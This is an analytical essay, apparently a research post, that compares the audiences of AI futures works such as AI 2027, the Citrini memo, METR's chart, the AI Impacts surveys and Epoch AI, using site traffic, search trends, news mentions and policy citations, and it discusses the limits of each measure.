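| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LessWrong | 1.8 million | 35,273 | 4 min 30 s |
| 80,000 Hours | 987,900 | 44,484 | 2 min 37 s |
| AI 2027 | not given | 65,045 | 2 min 45 s |
| Epoch AI | 409,800 | 123,050 | 1 min 18 s |
| METR | 188,200 | 246,847 | 1 min 18 s |
| AI Futures Project | 73,500 | 497,627 | 50 s |

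Similarweb's page on AI 2027 lists 88.2 million visits for Goodreads, a book review site that Similarweb's software placed among the ten websites most similar to AI 2027. This figure could be mistaken for AI 2027's own monthly traffic, which is about a hundred times smaller.

LessWrong's operator has published its own figures, which allow a rough check of Similarweb's estimates. Similarweb estimated 3.21 pages per visit, so 1.8 million visits in October make about 5.8 million page views. That is about three times the operator's own monthly average of 1.8 million, based on 22 million page views for the whole year. Similarweb's estimate isn't necessarily wrong, because October may have been busier than usual and many of the forum's technically minded users may block the software that the operator uses for counting.

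Comparisons between sites should be more reliable than the absolute numbers, provided the errors are similar for each site. LessWrong's own count of users for 2025 is 2.3 times Similarweb's estimate of its October visits, and the ratio for Epoch is 2.4. Similarweb may be overestimating both, but it seems to have their relative sizes about right.

AI 2027's total is missing, but its rank is between those of 80,000 Hours and Epoch, so it probably had between about 410,000 and 990,000 visits in October. It could have had somewhat more than that, because firms may use page views as well as visits to rank websites, and visitors to 80,000 Hours open twice as many pages per visit as visitors to AI 2027.

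In that month, then, AI 2027 had somewhere between the same number of visits as Epoch and about two and a half times as many. The story's lead depends heavily on the window:

| Window | AI 2027 | Epoch AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per week, story's first month against Epoch's yearly average | 250,000 visitors | 19,000 users | 13 |
| All of 2025 | 5 million users | 987,000 users | 5 |
| October 2025, estimated | 410,000–990,000 visits | 409,800 visits | 1–2.4 |

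The last row counts visits instead of people. Someone who checks Epoch's benchmark scores every week adds four or five visits a month, while someone who has finished a story has less reason to come back. Part of the fall from 5 to 2.4 or less therefore comes from the change of unit, and the rest probably comes from the story's age. It's impressive that the scenario still matched or beat a busy research institute's entire website six months after publication.

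AI 2027's lead over Epoch is slightly larger in hours than in visits. Multiplying visits by average length gives AI 2027 between 19,000 and 45,000 hours in October, and Epoch about 9,000. But the average visit to AI 2027 lasted an estimated 2 minutes 45 seconds, which isn't enough to read its 71 pages. If a full reading takes an hour, that average means at most about one visit in 22 could have been a complete reading in one sitting. The estimate may be too low, because some tools can't measure how long a person stays on the last page they open, and nearly all of the story is on one page.

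Metaculus has no comparable visit total. Similarweb (2026) ranked it 114,216th in the world in February 2026, slightly above Epoch's position four months earlier, which suggests a few hundred thousand visits a month at most. The average visit lasted just over three minutes. Good Judgment, the forecasting company known for its superforecasters, ranked far lower, at 840,388th.

The same list contains two websites of numerical forecasts that do have huge audiences. Polymarket, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities, ranked 836th, and its rival Kalshi ranked 3,362nd. On the October list, Goodreads ranked 412th with 88.2 million visits and a large archive of scientific papers ranked 2,324th with 25.8 million, so Polymarket probably had tens of millions. Few of Polymarket's visitors come to read about AI, and many have money at stake, but its success suggests that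 the public has some appetite for probabilities.

### Whether METR's chart has a mass audience

A chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is the sober work on AI most likely to have reached a mass audience. METR paid software experts to do programming and AI research tasks and timed them, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. The chart shows the length of task each new model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. That length doubled about every seven months for several years, and more recently every three to four months.

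The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says that METR's chart has captured the public's attention more than any other data about AI. The journalist described AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers as obsessed with the chart, and repeated a half-serious claim that it is holding up the world's stock markets. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, said that METR's results had reached audiences beyond the Silicon Valley AI community.

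None of these claims includes a number. The groups in the article are also mostly professionals with a direct interest in AI, who are far fewer than "the public". METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, recommends a magazine article about the chart but gives no figures for visitors, downloads or views. The estimate of 188,200 visits to METR's website in October 2025 is less than half of Epoch's, though the article came out six months later and traffic may have risen a lot by then.

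Website visits probably understate the reach of METR's chart much more than they understate a story's. The chart fits in a single post on a phone, so people can see all of it in ten seconds without visiting METR's website. A post about AI 2027 can at best direct people to the 71 pages elsewhere. A fair comparison would require a count of how many times people saw the chart in posts, news articles and slides, and nobody has added that up.

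People who see the chart also don't always understand it. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, as saying that people read too much into it. Optimists have used it as proof that human-level AI is close, and people worried about AI have used it as evidence of coming disaster. The chart covers programming and AI research tasks, not human-level AI or disaster, and some critics doubt that it measures even those tasks properly.

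The chart is good evidence that a measurement can become famous among specialists and investors without characters or a plot. The evidence that it has a mass audience is mostly one journalist's impression. Part of its appeal may be that people use it to tell their own stories about where the line goes next. METR's researchers also make explicit forecasts. In February 2026, one of them published a model of when AI might do nearly all AI research and development, a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. METR's progress report included only one sentence about the simplified model.

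## Search interest and news mentions

The claim that METR's chart is famous comes mostly from journalists' impressions. Search and news data are a better test of such claims, because anyone can collect them without asking the publisher. The same rules also apply to both stories and forecasts, though they suit some works better than others.

### How Google Trends builds its index

Google Trends is a free tool that shows how interest in a search term changes over time. Google takes a sample of searches and, for each day or week, divides the number for the term by the number of all searches from the same place and period. It then scales the results so that the highest point in the comparison is 100:

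Index = 100 × share of searches for the term ÷ highest share of any term in the comparison

Because of the scaling, a brief spike can make steady interest look trivial even when the steady interest is larger in total. Suppose that Google handles the same number of searches every week, and someone compares a story with a forecasting website over a year:

| | Story | Forecasting website |
| --- | --- | --- |
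| Searches in the story's first week | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| Searches in each of the other 51 weeks | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Total searches | 101,000 | 208,000 |
| Index in the first week | 100 | 8 |
| Index in each of the other weeks | 2 | 8 |

People searched for the website about twice as often as for the story (the weekly scores add up to 416 and 202), but on the graph the story has a tall peak and the website is a flat line near the bottom. If someone looks up the two terms separately, Google scales each to its own highest point, so both reach 100 even though the story's peak is 12.5 times as high.

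The scale also limits how large an increase the index can show. A rise from 1 to 100 is a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude, though *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites Google Trends for the claim that public interest in AI rose by "several orders of magnitude" after ChatGPT's launch.

### Works without a searchable name

"AI 2027" is a poor search term for measuring interest in the scenario because people also type those words when looking for a conference, a university course or a share tip for 2027. Such searches will become more common as the year approaches. Putting the phrase in quotation marks removes searches for "AI conference 2027" but keeps "AI 2027 conference". Adding the word "scenario" removes most of the irrelevant searches, but it also removes searches for the title alone.

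An expert survey can score close to zero on Google Trends even if many people looked for its results, because they may not have searched for its title. AI Impacts published its 2023 survey of AI researchers as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which few people would type into a search box. Someone who heard about the survey on the radio would more likely try "AI extinction survey". Tracking searches for the group's name doesn't solve this, because "AI impacts" also appears in searches like "how AI impacts jobs".

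"Citrini" is a much better search term because it is unusual, but the firm of that name publishes many reports. MarketWatch's *Research firm declares 'end of the AI trade as we know it'* (2026) covered a new one in November, so a rise in searches that month would probably have little to do with the February memo.

Wikipedia's page views avoid the scaling problem because they are absolute counts. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily figures for every article and tries to separate people from bots, though repeat views still count. A bigger problem is that a work needs its own article for its views to be counted separately. Matt Shumer's viral essay has one, but the AI Impacts surveys get only a few lines in a long article on existential risk from AI. The surveys deserve credit for some of that article's views, but the counts don't show how many.

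There don't seem to be any published comparisons of AI stories and forecasts using either measure.

### How news databases count mentions

Researchers most often count news mentions with two databases, GDELT and Media Cloud. GDELT monitors online news around the world and returns links to articles that match a keyword. Media Cloud counts matching stories within chosen lists of outlets, such as national newspapers in one country. Both can give the count as a share of all stories, which corrects for days when outlets publish more.

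A raw count of matches can be far too high. Ryazanov and colleagues used Google to search 18 popular news sites for articles about AI and retrieved 15,539. Of these, 4,827 were duplicates or near-duplicates, partly because the team searched for several related keywords and partly because publishers rerun articles under new headlines. Another 4,525 mentioned AI only outside the article text. Removing these and articles in other languages left 6,055, so the raw count was about 2.6 times the final count.

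News agencies add to the duplication because many sites carry the same story. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026), an article about the Citrini memo, appeared on at least two investors' websites, so a simple count would treat it as two mentions. Counting both overstates how many newsrooms chose to cover the memo, but it can be reasonable when measuring readership, because the second copy may have reached people who would never have seen the first.

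Paywalls and dead links make counts of news mentions too low. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 921,057 links from GDELT for AI-related keywords in six countries. Limiting them to recognised news outlets left 178,172, and the researchers could get the text of only 31,252. Ryazanov and colleagues left out all subscription sites, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. A sample of free news probably misses much of the coverage of forecasts, since subscription papers write a lot for investors and officials.

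No published count appears to compare news mentions of AI scenarios with mentions of forecasts or expert surveys. The closest research is on prediction markets. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) found that news articles cited a market's odds about a third more often after a sharp price move than at comparable times for the same market. Other forecasts may also get more coverage when they change. The pattern didn't clearly hold for technology markets, possibly because reporters already cover product announcements and have little reason to quote the odds.

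A proper comparison wouldn't be hard. A researcher would list every AI scenario, forecast and survey that a fixed set of organisations published in, say, 2025, including obscure ones. They would search the same outlets for each work over its first month and first year, count duplicate articles once, and check a sample of the matches for relevance. If a search for "AI 2027" returned 400 matches and 30 of 100 checked articles were about the scenario, the estimate would be 120 articles. The researcher would also have to look for articles that report a survey's result without naming it, or they would undercount coverage of surveys.

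### The Citrini memo

The best-documented case is Citrini Research's "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", published with Alap Shah on February 22, 2026. In this fictional memo from June 2028, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which allows further layoffs. Cheap rivals written with AI tools take business from delivery apps such as DoorDash, and AI agents find ways to avoid Visa and Mastercard fees. The memo calls the resulting growth "ghost GDP", output that appears in national statistics but never reaches ordinary consumers. Well-paid people stop paying their mortgages, unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the American stock market falls 38% from its peak.

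Reports of how many views the memo had on X differ by a factor of two. Bando, a newsletter, gave 10.3 million, Linas gave 16 million, and FXStreet's *Citrini's AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026) gave more than 22 million. The count was rising quickly, so all three could have been right at the time, though none is a count of readers. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave 85 million views for Shumer's essay at the end of that week, about four times the highest figure for the memo.

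On Monday, February 23, the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, or 1.66%. Vlastelica and Ford reported in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone fell at least 6%, and Uber, Visa and Mastercard at least 4%. IBM lost 13%, its worst day since 2000. Linas reported that Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal, Fortune, CNN and at least a dozen other outlets had covered the memo by the end of the day. One market strategist told Bloomberg's reporters that "a literal work of fiction" had sent the market into a tailspin.

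The trading firm Citadel Securities replied the next day with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which begins with current data. Unemployment was 4.28%, job adverts for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and the share of survey respondents who used AI for work every day was fairly stable. The firm then argued that companies usually adopt new technology slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. It also argued that the cost of computing would limit automation. Replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than is used now, the extra demand would raise its price, and companies would keep people for any task that cost more to automate.

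The firm's main economic argument is that output can't surge while demand collapses. By definition, everything an economy produces is counted as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so if output rises, at least one of these must rise too. This argument is weaker than it looks as a reply to the memo, because in the story's boom, companies put record profits into AI computing, which counts as investment. The jobs data are a better reply, but only to the beginning of the story, in which mass layoffs start in early 2026, and they can't show what will happen in 2028.

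The economist Paul Krugman objected more directly in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He wrote that AI could cause a recession only if the people and companies that lost out had so much debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. The memo includes such debts, but Krugman saw no evidence for them.

The rebuttal almost certainly got less attention than the memo, though no view or download figure for it seems to be public. Lichtenberg (2026) summarised its arguments at length in a Fortune article, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. That article also explains the memo, so a count of news mentions would include it for both. The Reuters article and Krugman's newsletter discuss only the memo.

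This is a poor test of whether stories generally get more coverage than data. Citadel Securities marked its note for institutional clients, and replies usually get less attention than what they reply to. The rebuttal may even have received most of its coverage because of the memo. The firm had published a note on AI spending and inflation the week before, and comparing the coverage of the two notes would show how much the connection to a viral story helped.

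### Whether the memo caused the falls

Shares in several companies that the memo named fell much further than the market on Monday, the first trading day after publication, which is evidence that the memo moved share prices. The falls in DoorDash and the card companies are the most suggestive, because the memo described specific threats to their businesses.

But a lot else happened that Monday. The AI company Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. That explains IBM's fall better than the memo does. IBM is one of the 30 companies in the Dow, so its fall accounts for part of the Dow's 821-point drop. The same day, Nassim Taleb, a well-known writer on financial risk, warned of bankruptcies among software companies. Krugman added that investors were worried about new tariffs and a possible American attack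 on Iran.

Software shares had also been falling for months. The Bank for International Settlements' *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) reports that they lost almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026. Long Angle's *Software vs. AI Q1 2026*, an article for investors, dates one of the sharpest falls to February 3, almost three weeks before the memo, and the low point to February 23, followed by a partial recovery in March. The memo can't have caused the earlier losses, and the recovery suggests that it didn't permanently change what most investors thought software companies were worth.

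Economists usually separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that from what it did:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly it follows the market. DoorDash fell 6.6% on Monday. If its β were 1.5 and its α close to zero, a 1.66% fall in the market would predict a fall of 2.5%, which leaves 4.1 percentage points to explain. The next step would be to compare companies named in the memo with similar ones that it left out, though the named companies may be ones that investors were already nervous about.

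*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an event study from that week, but it doesn't isolate the memo's effect. Its main window is the three days centred on Tuesday, February 24, which also include Anthropic's announcement and the other news. The sharpest falls were among companies whose income depended most on old computer systems staying in use. This fits Anthropic's announcement at least as well as it fits the memo, and the paper calls its results exploratory.

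The memo probably contributed to the fall in the delivery and payment companies' share prices. The claim that it took 821 points off the Dow is much weaker. An economist at Bank of America compared the episode to a bank run started by an unfounded rumour, which matters only because people are already close to panic. If that is right, the same memo might have had no visible effect in a calmer month.

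Falling share prices also drew attention to the memo. They gave financial reporters a reason to write about the memo, and some of its audience came from that coverage. Citrini's reputation grew as well. Bloomberg called the firm "little known" in February. In November, MarketWatch called it "well-regarded" and linked its newest report to movements in Asian technology shares.

### The AI Impacts surveys

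The surveys by AI Impacts are probably the best-known sober work on the future of AI. The group has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when AI will outperform people and how good or bad the results will be:

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of AI beating people at every task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
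| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The 2023 sample is large, but its size doesn't correct for the 85% of invited people who didn't answer. If 45% of those who answered thought there was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only 20% of those who didn't answer would have agreed, the figure for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 45% + 0.85 × 20%, or about 24%. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the two groups differ that much.

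The survey results also depend heavily on wording. The 2047 date is for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every *occupation*, respondents gave a date of 2116. They also gave a 10% chance that machines would reach the task milestone by 2027, the year in the title of the scenario *AI 2027*.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. The median was 10% for a version of the question limited to those outcomes resulting from a loss of control of AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, which may explain the contradiction. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave these outcomes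 at least a 10% chance.

The extinction figures became the best known. In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that over 700 researchers had taken part in the 2022 survey, and that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. But each person answered only some of the questions, and only 162 answered that one, so "half" meant about 80 people. When the 2023 results came out, New Scientist put the 5% chance of extinction in its headline, though a headline about the 68% who were optimistic or the year 2116 would have been just as accurate.

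Editors have a reason to choose the frightening number, since experiments have found that negative words in headlines attract clicks. But these examples are famous because they were alarming, so they can't show that news articles usually lead with a survey's worst figure. Testing that would require collecting all the articles about a survey and recording which result each one put first. Nobody seems to have done this for the AI Impacts surveys.

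A story can draw interest to a survey even when the results aren't alarming. After the sell-off, the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked finance experts whether a productivity boom from AI would substantially lower the value of companies with many office workers. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. The center's article *A New Kind of AI Worry* introduces these results with a long quotation from the Citrini memo and calls the memo "an oddly gripping read" compared with most investment research.

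### What AI news is mostly about

Systematic samples of the news show that most coverage of AI is about things other than extinction and other dramatic futures. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. Existential risks, which included extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.24% of these articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and election misinformation, appeared in 50.6%, and legal risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%.

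The existential share of articles about harm was 9.1% in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones. Existential risks appeared in fewer than 3% of all 42,853 articles that the researchers could read. The model's mistakes included clearly wrong labels for about 15% of a sample that the researchers checked, but if most articles had been about extinction, errors at that rate would be unlikely to hide it.

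Their six-country study found a similar pattern. The leading categories overall were economic harms, environmental harms, and deliberate misuse such as fraud. Allaham and colleagues noted that misinformation and AI safety, both prominent in research, weren't among them. This suggests that journalists stress more tangible harms than researchers do, but the comparison is loose because the team counted news articles and only cited examples of the research. The study's safety category, which appeared in about 20% of American articles, also combined dangerous AI with AI that doesn't work well. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about AI that fails, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction.

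News about AI became more alarming after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before and after the launch and found that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read samples of the sentences with such language. The share describing vague threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13–16% to 28–31%, but much of the overall rise came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams.

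These studies weaken any claim that dramatic futures dominate the news, but they don't measure how much coverage scenarios get. The news articles they cover were all published before AI 2027 and the Citrini memo. The studies also sort articles by subject and have no separate category for predictions. The Citrini memo is about unemployment and a financial crash, so an article about it would fall under societal risk, along with a report on workers who had already lost their jobs.

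## Citations in research and policy documents

People who cite a work usually need it for something they are writing, so a citation takes more effort than a click or a share. Researchers can count citations, like news mentions, without asking the publisher. But each of the main citation indexes misses some citations, and these gaps affect stories and official reports differently.

### How the indexes find citations

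Google Scholar searches the web for academic papers and similar documents, reads their reference lists, and groups references that seem to point to the same work. It can create an entry for a work it has never found online if other documents cite it, so even a website like AI 2027 can have a citation count. The count includes citations from student theses and preprints (papers posted before peer review). It changes as Google adds and removes documents, so a count is hard to use without a date.

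Altmetric searches news, social media and policy documents for mentions of research that has an identifier, most often a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that a publisher registers for a document).

Overton, a policy document database launched in 2019, holds more than 22 million documents from over 2,700 sources. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it finds citations. The software picks out text that looks like a reference, extracts details such as the title and year, and searches for them in Crossref, a large registry of DOIs. It also compares the text with the policy documents that Overton already holds. Overton keeps one index for citations of research, with about 28 million entries, and another for citations of other policy documents, with about 10 million.

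The share of papers found to have policy citations depends heavily on the index used. Fang and colleagues found that Altmetric had a policy citation for 1.12% of 12.3 million papers from 2012 to 2018. Another team led by Fang found policy citations for 3.9% of papers using Overton, according to Overton's blog, and Pinheiro and colleagues later found 5.8%. The studies used different sets of papers, so Overton's wider coverage may not explain all of the gap.

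### What the indexes miss

Overton's research index can't easily find works without a DOI, which include most websites and many think-tank reports. Overton says it finds more than 95% of citations, but a Virginia Tech report that repeats this figure adds that Overton sometimes misses works outside Crossref. A high success rate for journal articles is weak evidence that Overton finds most citations to websites.

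Citation counts can also be wrong because the list of works to look up is incomplete. Staff at the United Nations University (UNU) took the list of their own publications from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, but found that several of the university's institutes had no entry in it. They had to add records from Crossref and search by institution name. A study of AI forecasts that took its list from an academic catalogue could similarly omit AI 2027 and miss its citations.

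Language also affects which citations Overton finds. English documents make up 67.1% of its collection but contain 83.3% of the research citations it has found. Murat and colleagues explain that the software works best on Western reference styles and has trouble matching references in Chinese and Japanese. Overton is therefore more likely to miss a citation of the AI Impacts survey by a Japanese ministry writing in Japanese than one by a British ministry writing in English.

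No public index can search private documents. Plum Analytics' *Measuring Societal Impact with PlumX Metrics and Overton* acknowledges that many kinds of organisation write policy documents and that some never publish them. An unpublished briefing for a minister could rely entirely on a forecast without adding to the forecast's citation count.

Even public documents often leave out their sources. In Overton's collection, only 4.7% of government documents cite any research, compared with 20.9% of documents from intergovernmental bodies and 31.0% from think tanks. Murat and colleagues suggest that governments may pay little attention to research, or that officials may consult it without citing it. Overton's founder told Singapore Management University Libraries that the closer documents are to legislation, the less likely they are to cite academic research. By then, someone has usually restated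 the research in a think-tank briefing or similar document.

Think tanks account for a surprisingly large share of what the indexes call policy citations. Governments produced 85.7% of the documents in Overton, but nearly half of the documents that cite research came from other sources. That figure comes from multiplying each group's share of all documents by the fraction of its documents that cite research. A work with 20 policy citations may have influenced several governments, or it may be popular among a few think tanks.

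### Which AI research policy documents cite

Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to study policy documents about AI, whose number has grown substantially since 2018. The research these documents cite comes mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and the United States is its main producer and funder. The researchers analysed only references to scientific articles, so their results don't measure how often policy documents cite websites, including those that publish AI scenarios.

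Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, studied 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations cited between 2015 and 2023. Those organisations had directly cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015. Another 93.3% or so were connected indirectly, through a chain of citations from a policy document to the paper, which is too common to help distinguish influential papers from the rest.

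The direct citations went disproportionately to researchers whom policy documents had cited before. A paper had a more than 10% chance of a policy citation when one of its co-authors had at least eight earlier papers cited in policy documents. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the scientists with policy citations produced 30% of the cited papers. Influence was less concentrated in data science and AI, where 3.5% of such scientists produced the same share and there was no clear group of leading scientists who worked together.

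This leaves more room for newcomers in AI than in climate science, though fame with the public may not help them much. Asatani and colleagues compared climate papers on nearly identical subjects and found that policy documents cited 50.1% of those by the most influential scientists and 28.1% of the others. Many of the influential scientists had helped write the reports of the UN's climate panel. Personal contact with the people who write policy documents may explain part of the difference, and so may better papers.

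### Comparing a story, a survey, a forecast and an official report

Nobody seems to have published dated citation counts for a matched set of works on the future of AI. A sensible set would contain AI 2027 and three sober works from about the same period:

- the AI Impacts survey, which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also published as a journal article
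- METR's research on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which Kwa (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published with 24 co-authors
- the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)

| Work | First published | Age in early December 2026 | Why an index might miss citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027 | April 3, 2025 | 20 months | Website and PDF, apparently without a DOI |
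| AI Impacts survey | January 5, 2024 | 35 months | Separate preprint and journal article |
| METR's task-length paper | March 18, 2025 | 20 months | Preprint DOI outside Crossref, a conference version, and a change of title |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | February 3, 2026 | 10 months | Several editions, and an official report rather than a journal article |

Citation searches can miss even a well-known work such as METR's paper "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks". The preprint's DOI is registered with DataCite rather than Crossref, so Overton's usual search may not find it. The word "Software" was later added to the title, which makes matching by title harder. Anyone counting citations to the paper should search for both titles and then remove duplicates.

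Overton treats official reports such as the AI Safety Report as policy documents, so when another government cites the report, the citation belongs in the index of policy-to-policy citations. Someone who searched only the research index could conclude that governments ignore it. The count also depends on whether it includes earlier editions. For example, the Centre for Future Generations used the report as a source for scenarios whose content it finalised in April 2025, ten months before the 2026 edition came out.

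Of the four works, AI 2027 is at the greatest disadvantage in Overton because it apparently has no DOI and isn't an official report. The policy index could still include it if Overton collects documents from its publisher, but otherwise Overton could miss a government's citation of it. Even if policymakers cited all four works equally often, Overton would probably rank AI 2027 last. The disadvantage is smaller in Google Scholar, which can list works without a DOI.

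Older works have also had more time to collect citations. The survey has been out for 35 months and AI 2027 for 20, so the survey needs 1.75 times as many citations to match AI 2027's average monthly rate. Asatani and colleagues found an average gap of one to two years between a paper's publication and its first citation by an intergovernmental body. If AI works follow the same pattern, these bodies may only now be starting to cite AI 2027 and METR's paper, and the 2026 AI Safety Report is too new for a fair count.

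AI 2027 has by far the largest published audience of the four, but without citation counts we can't say whether it also leads in citations. If it does, its lead is probably smaller, because extra video views don't necessarily lead to more papers citing it, and academics who need a number have a reason to cite a survey or a measurement instead. This is a guess.

A few recent papers show that at least some policy researchers cite both scenarios and forecasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), from two British AI policy groups, cites both the International AI Safety Report and the scenario AI 2040. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a numerical update that the AI Futures Project published the same month, which moved the group's expected date for an intelligence explosion back to 2027. This would count as a citation of the group behind AI 2027,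 but not of the scenario itself.

Some organisations avoid the matching problems by keeping their own lists. *OECD.AI in academic journals and papers* records publications that cite the OECD's work on AI, with notes on how they used it. One entry is a 2025 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* that cites the foresight report *Futures of Global AI Governance*. Lists like this can include works without a DOI, but they contain only what staff noticed, and the organisation benefits from a longer list.

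### The institutions that cite Epoch AI

Epoch AI counted 107 "notable mentions" in news media and reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Its four examples are the Financial Times, the International Energy Agency's report "Energy and AI", a Federal Reserve note on AI competition between advanced economies, and AI 2027's forecast of how quickly AI might become superintelligent. Epoch's website had about a fifth as many users as AI 2027's that year, but major institutions still cited Epoch.

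Epoch chose these examples to impress donors, and there is no similar list for AI 2027, so the examples don't show that Epoch has more policy citations. Federal Reserve staff write the Fed's series of notes and give their own views in them, so a citation there doesn't mean that the people who set interest rates have read Epoch's work.

The citations may not be of forecasts either. Epoch AI maintains databases of AI models, chips and data centres, which an energy agency or a central bank could use without relying on Epoch's forecasts. The total of 107 doesn't separate citations of measurements, such as last year's computing power, from citations of projections for the end of the decade.

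Think tanks seem to use Epoch's work often. In Epoch's survey of its audience, a research fellow at the Institute for Progress, which works on American science and technology policy, said that Epoch was probably the organisation he cited most. The policy director of the Centre for the Governance of AI said something similar. Overton counts think-tank papers as policy documents, so people like them could give Epoch a high policy citation count even if no official cited it.

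Rishi Bommasani told Epoch that his colleagues on the Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, use Epoch's material extensively. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, listed Epoch and the AI Index as separate sources for its scenarios, so some of Epoch's numbers may have reached it twice, once under Epoch's name and once under Stanford's.

### Forecasts inside stories

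*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement among Epoch's four examples, assumes that in March 2027 a company builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the best engineers' coding work faster and more cheaply. Its median estimate is that superintelligence would follow about a year later, but its 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The estimate depends on what the supplement calls the progress multiplier, or how many times faster AI software improves with help from AI than without it. One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of the multiplier came from a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The respondents estimated how much faster progress would be if each person at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times, with a typical value of about 5.

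Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of current progress comes from computing power, which the multiplier leaves out. They then multiplied by 2.5 because their imagined AIs would all be as good as the company's best researcher:

5 × 2 × 2.5 = 25

Another method, based on small polls of researchers, gave a multiplier of 26. A third gave 417, which they thought was too high. They settled on 25 for an AI that can do all the work of the best human researcher.

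The AI 2027 team later said that this modelling had influenced which milestones the story included and how much each one sped up research. The team couldn't remember how much the modelling had changed the pace of events, and said it had used the model mostly as a check, but it had imported its forecast of computing power directly into the story. Millions of people have therefore seen the results of these forecasts as events in a plot, though the traffic figures count them only as readers of the story.

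People who cite AI 2027 for its dates often don't cite the surveys or the Epoch work that those dates draw on, and most of them probably don't know about these sources. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that "a lot of people missed" the supplements, which he thought turned the scenario from a cool story into a contribution based on research.

The AI Futures Project has continued to use Epoch's work. Lifland told Epoch that, for a new forecasting model, his group had taken the recent rate of software progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one measure. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also discusses earlier forecasts, including one by Epoch. If a paper cites only the new model's predicted dates, Epoch's contribution to those dates is not counted.

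### Stories inside sober work, and the reverse

Stories also influence work for policymakers. The Centre for Future Generations names "What 2026 looks like", a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, as one of the models for its own scenarios. The think tank says the story gave it ideas for factors to track, such as how much computing power is available and how strongly organisations compete. It also got informal feedback from the AI 2027 team. It combined these influences with Epoch's research on trends in AI scaling and the International AI Safety Report's account of risks.

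*Europe 2031* is connected to all of these groups. It calls AI 2027 a major inspiration and thanks Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, for help and feedback. It also refers readers to the International AI Safety Report as an "authoritative" work on the risks of AI, but this praise is not fully independent, because some of the story's contributors are from the report's core writing team.

These connections make it hard to treat the audiences for scenarios and forecasts as rivals. A reader who learns about AI risks from Europe 2031 may have absorbed part of the Safety Report without opening it, and a policymaker who reads the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios may encounter an idea from Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Neither example shows how much of the original reaches the reader. A forecast with a range of more than 70 years can become a single month in a plot, and a reader who remembers only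 the month misses how uncertain the forecast was.

### Different reasons to cite a work

Writers cite works for different purposes, which a raw citation count does not distinguish. The simplest purpose is to provide evidence. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research, and cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that six years' worth of progress would soon happen in two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%.

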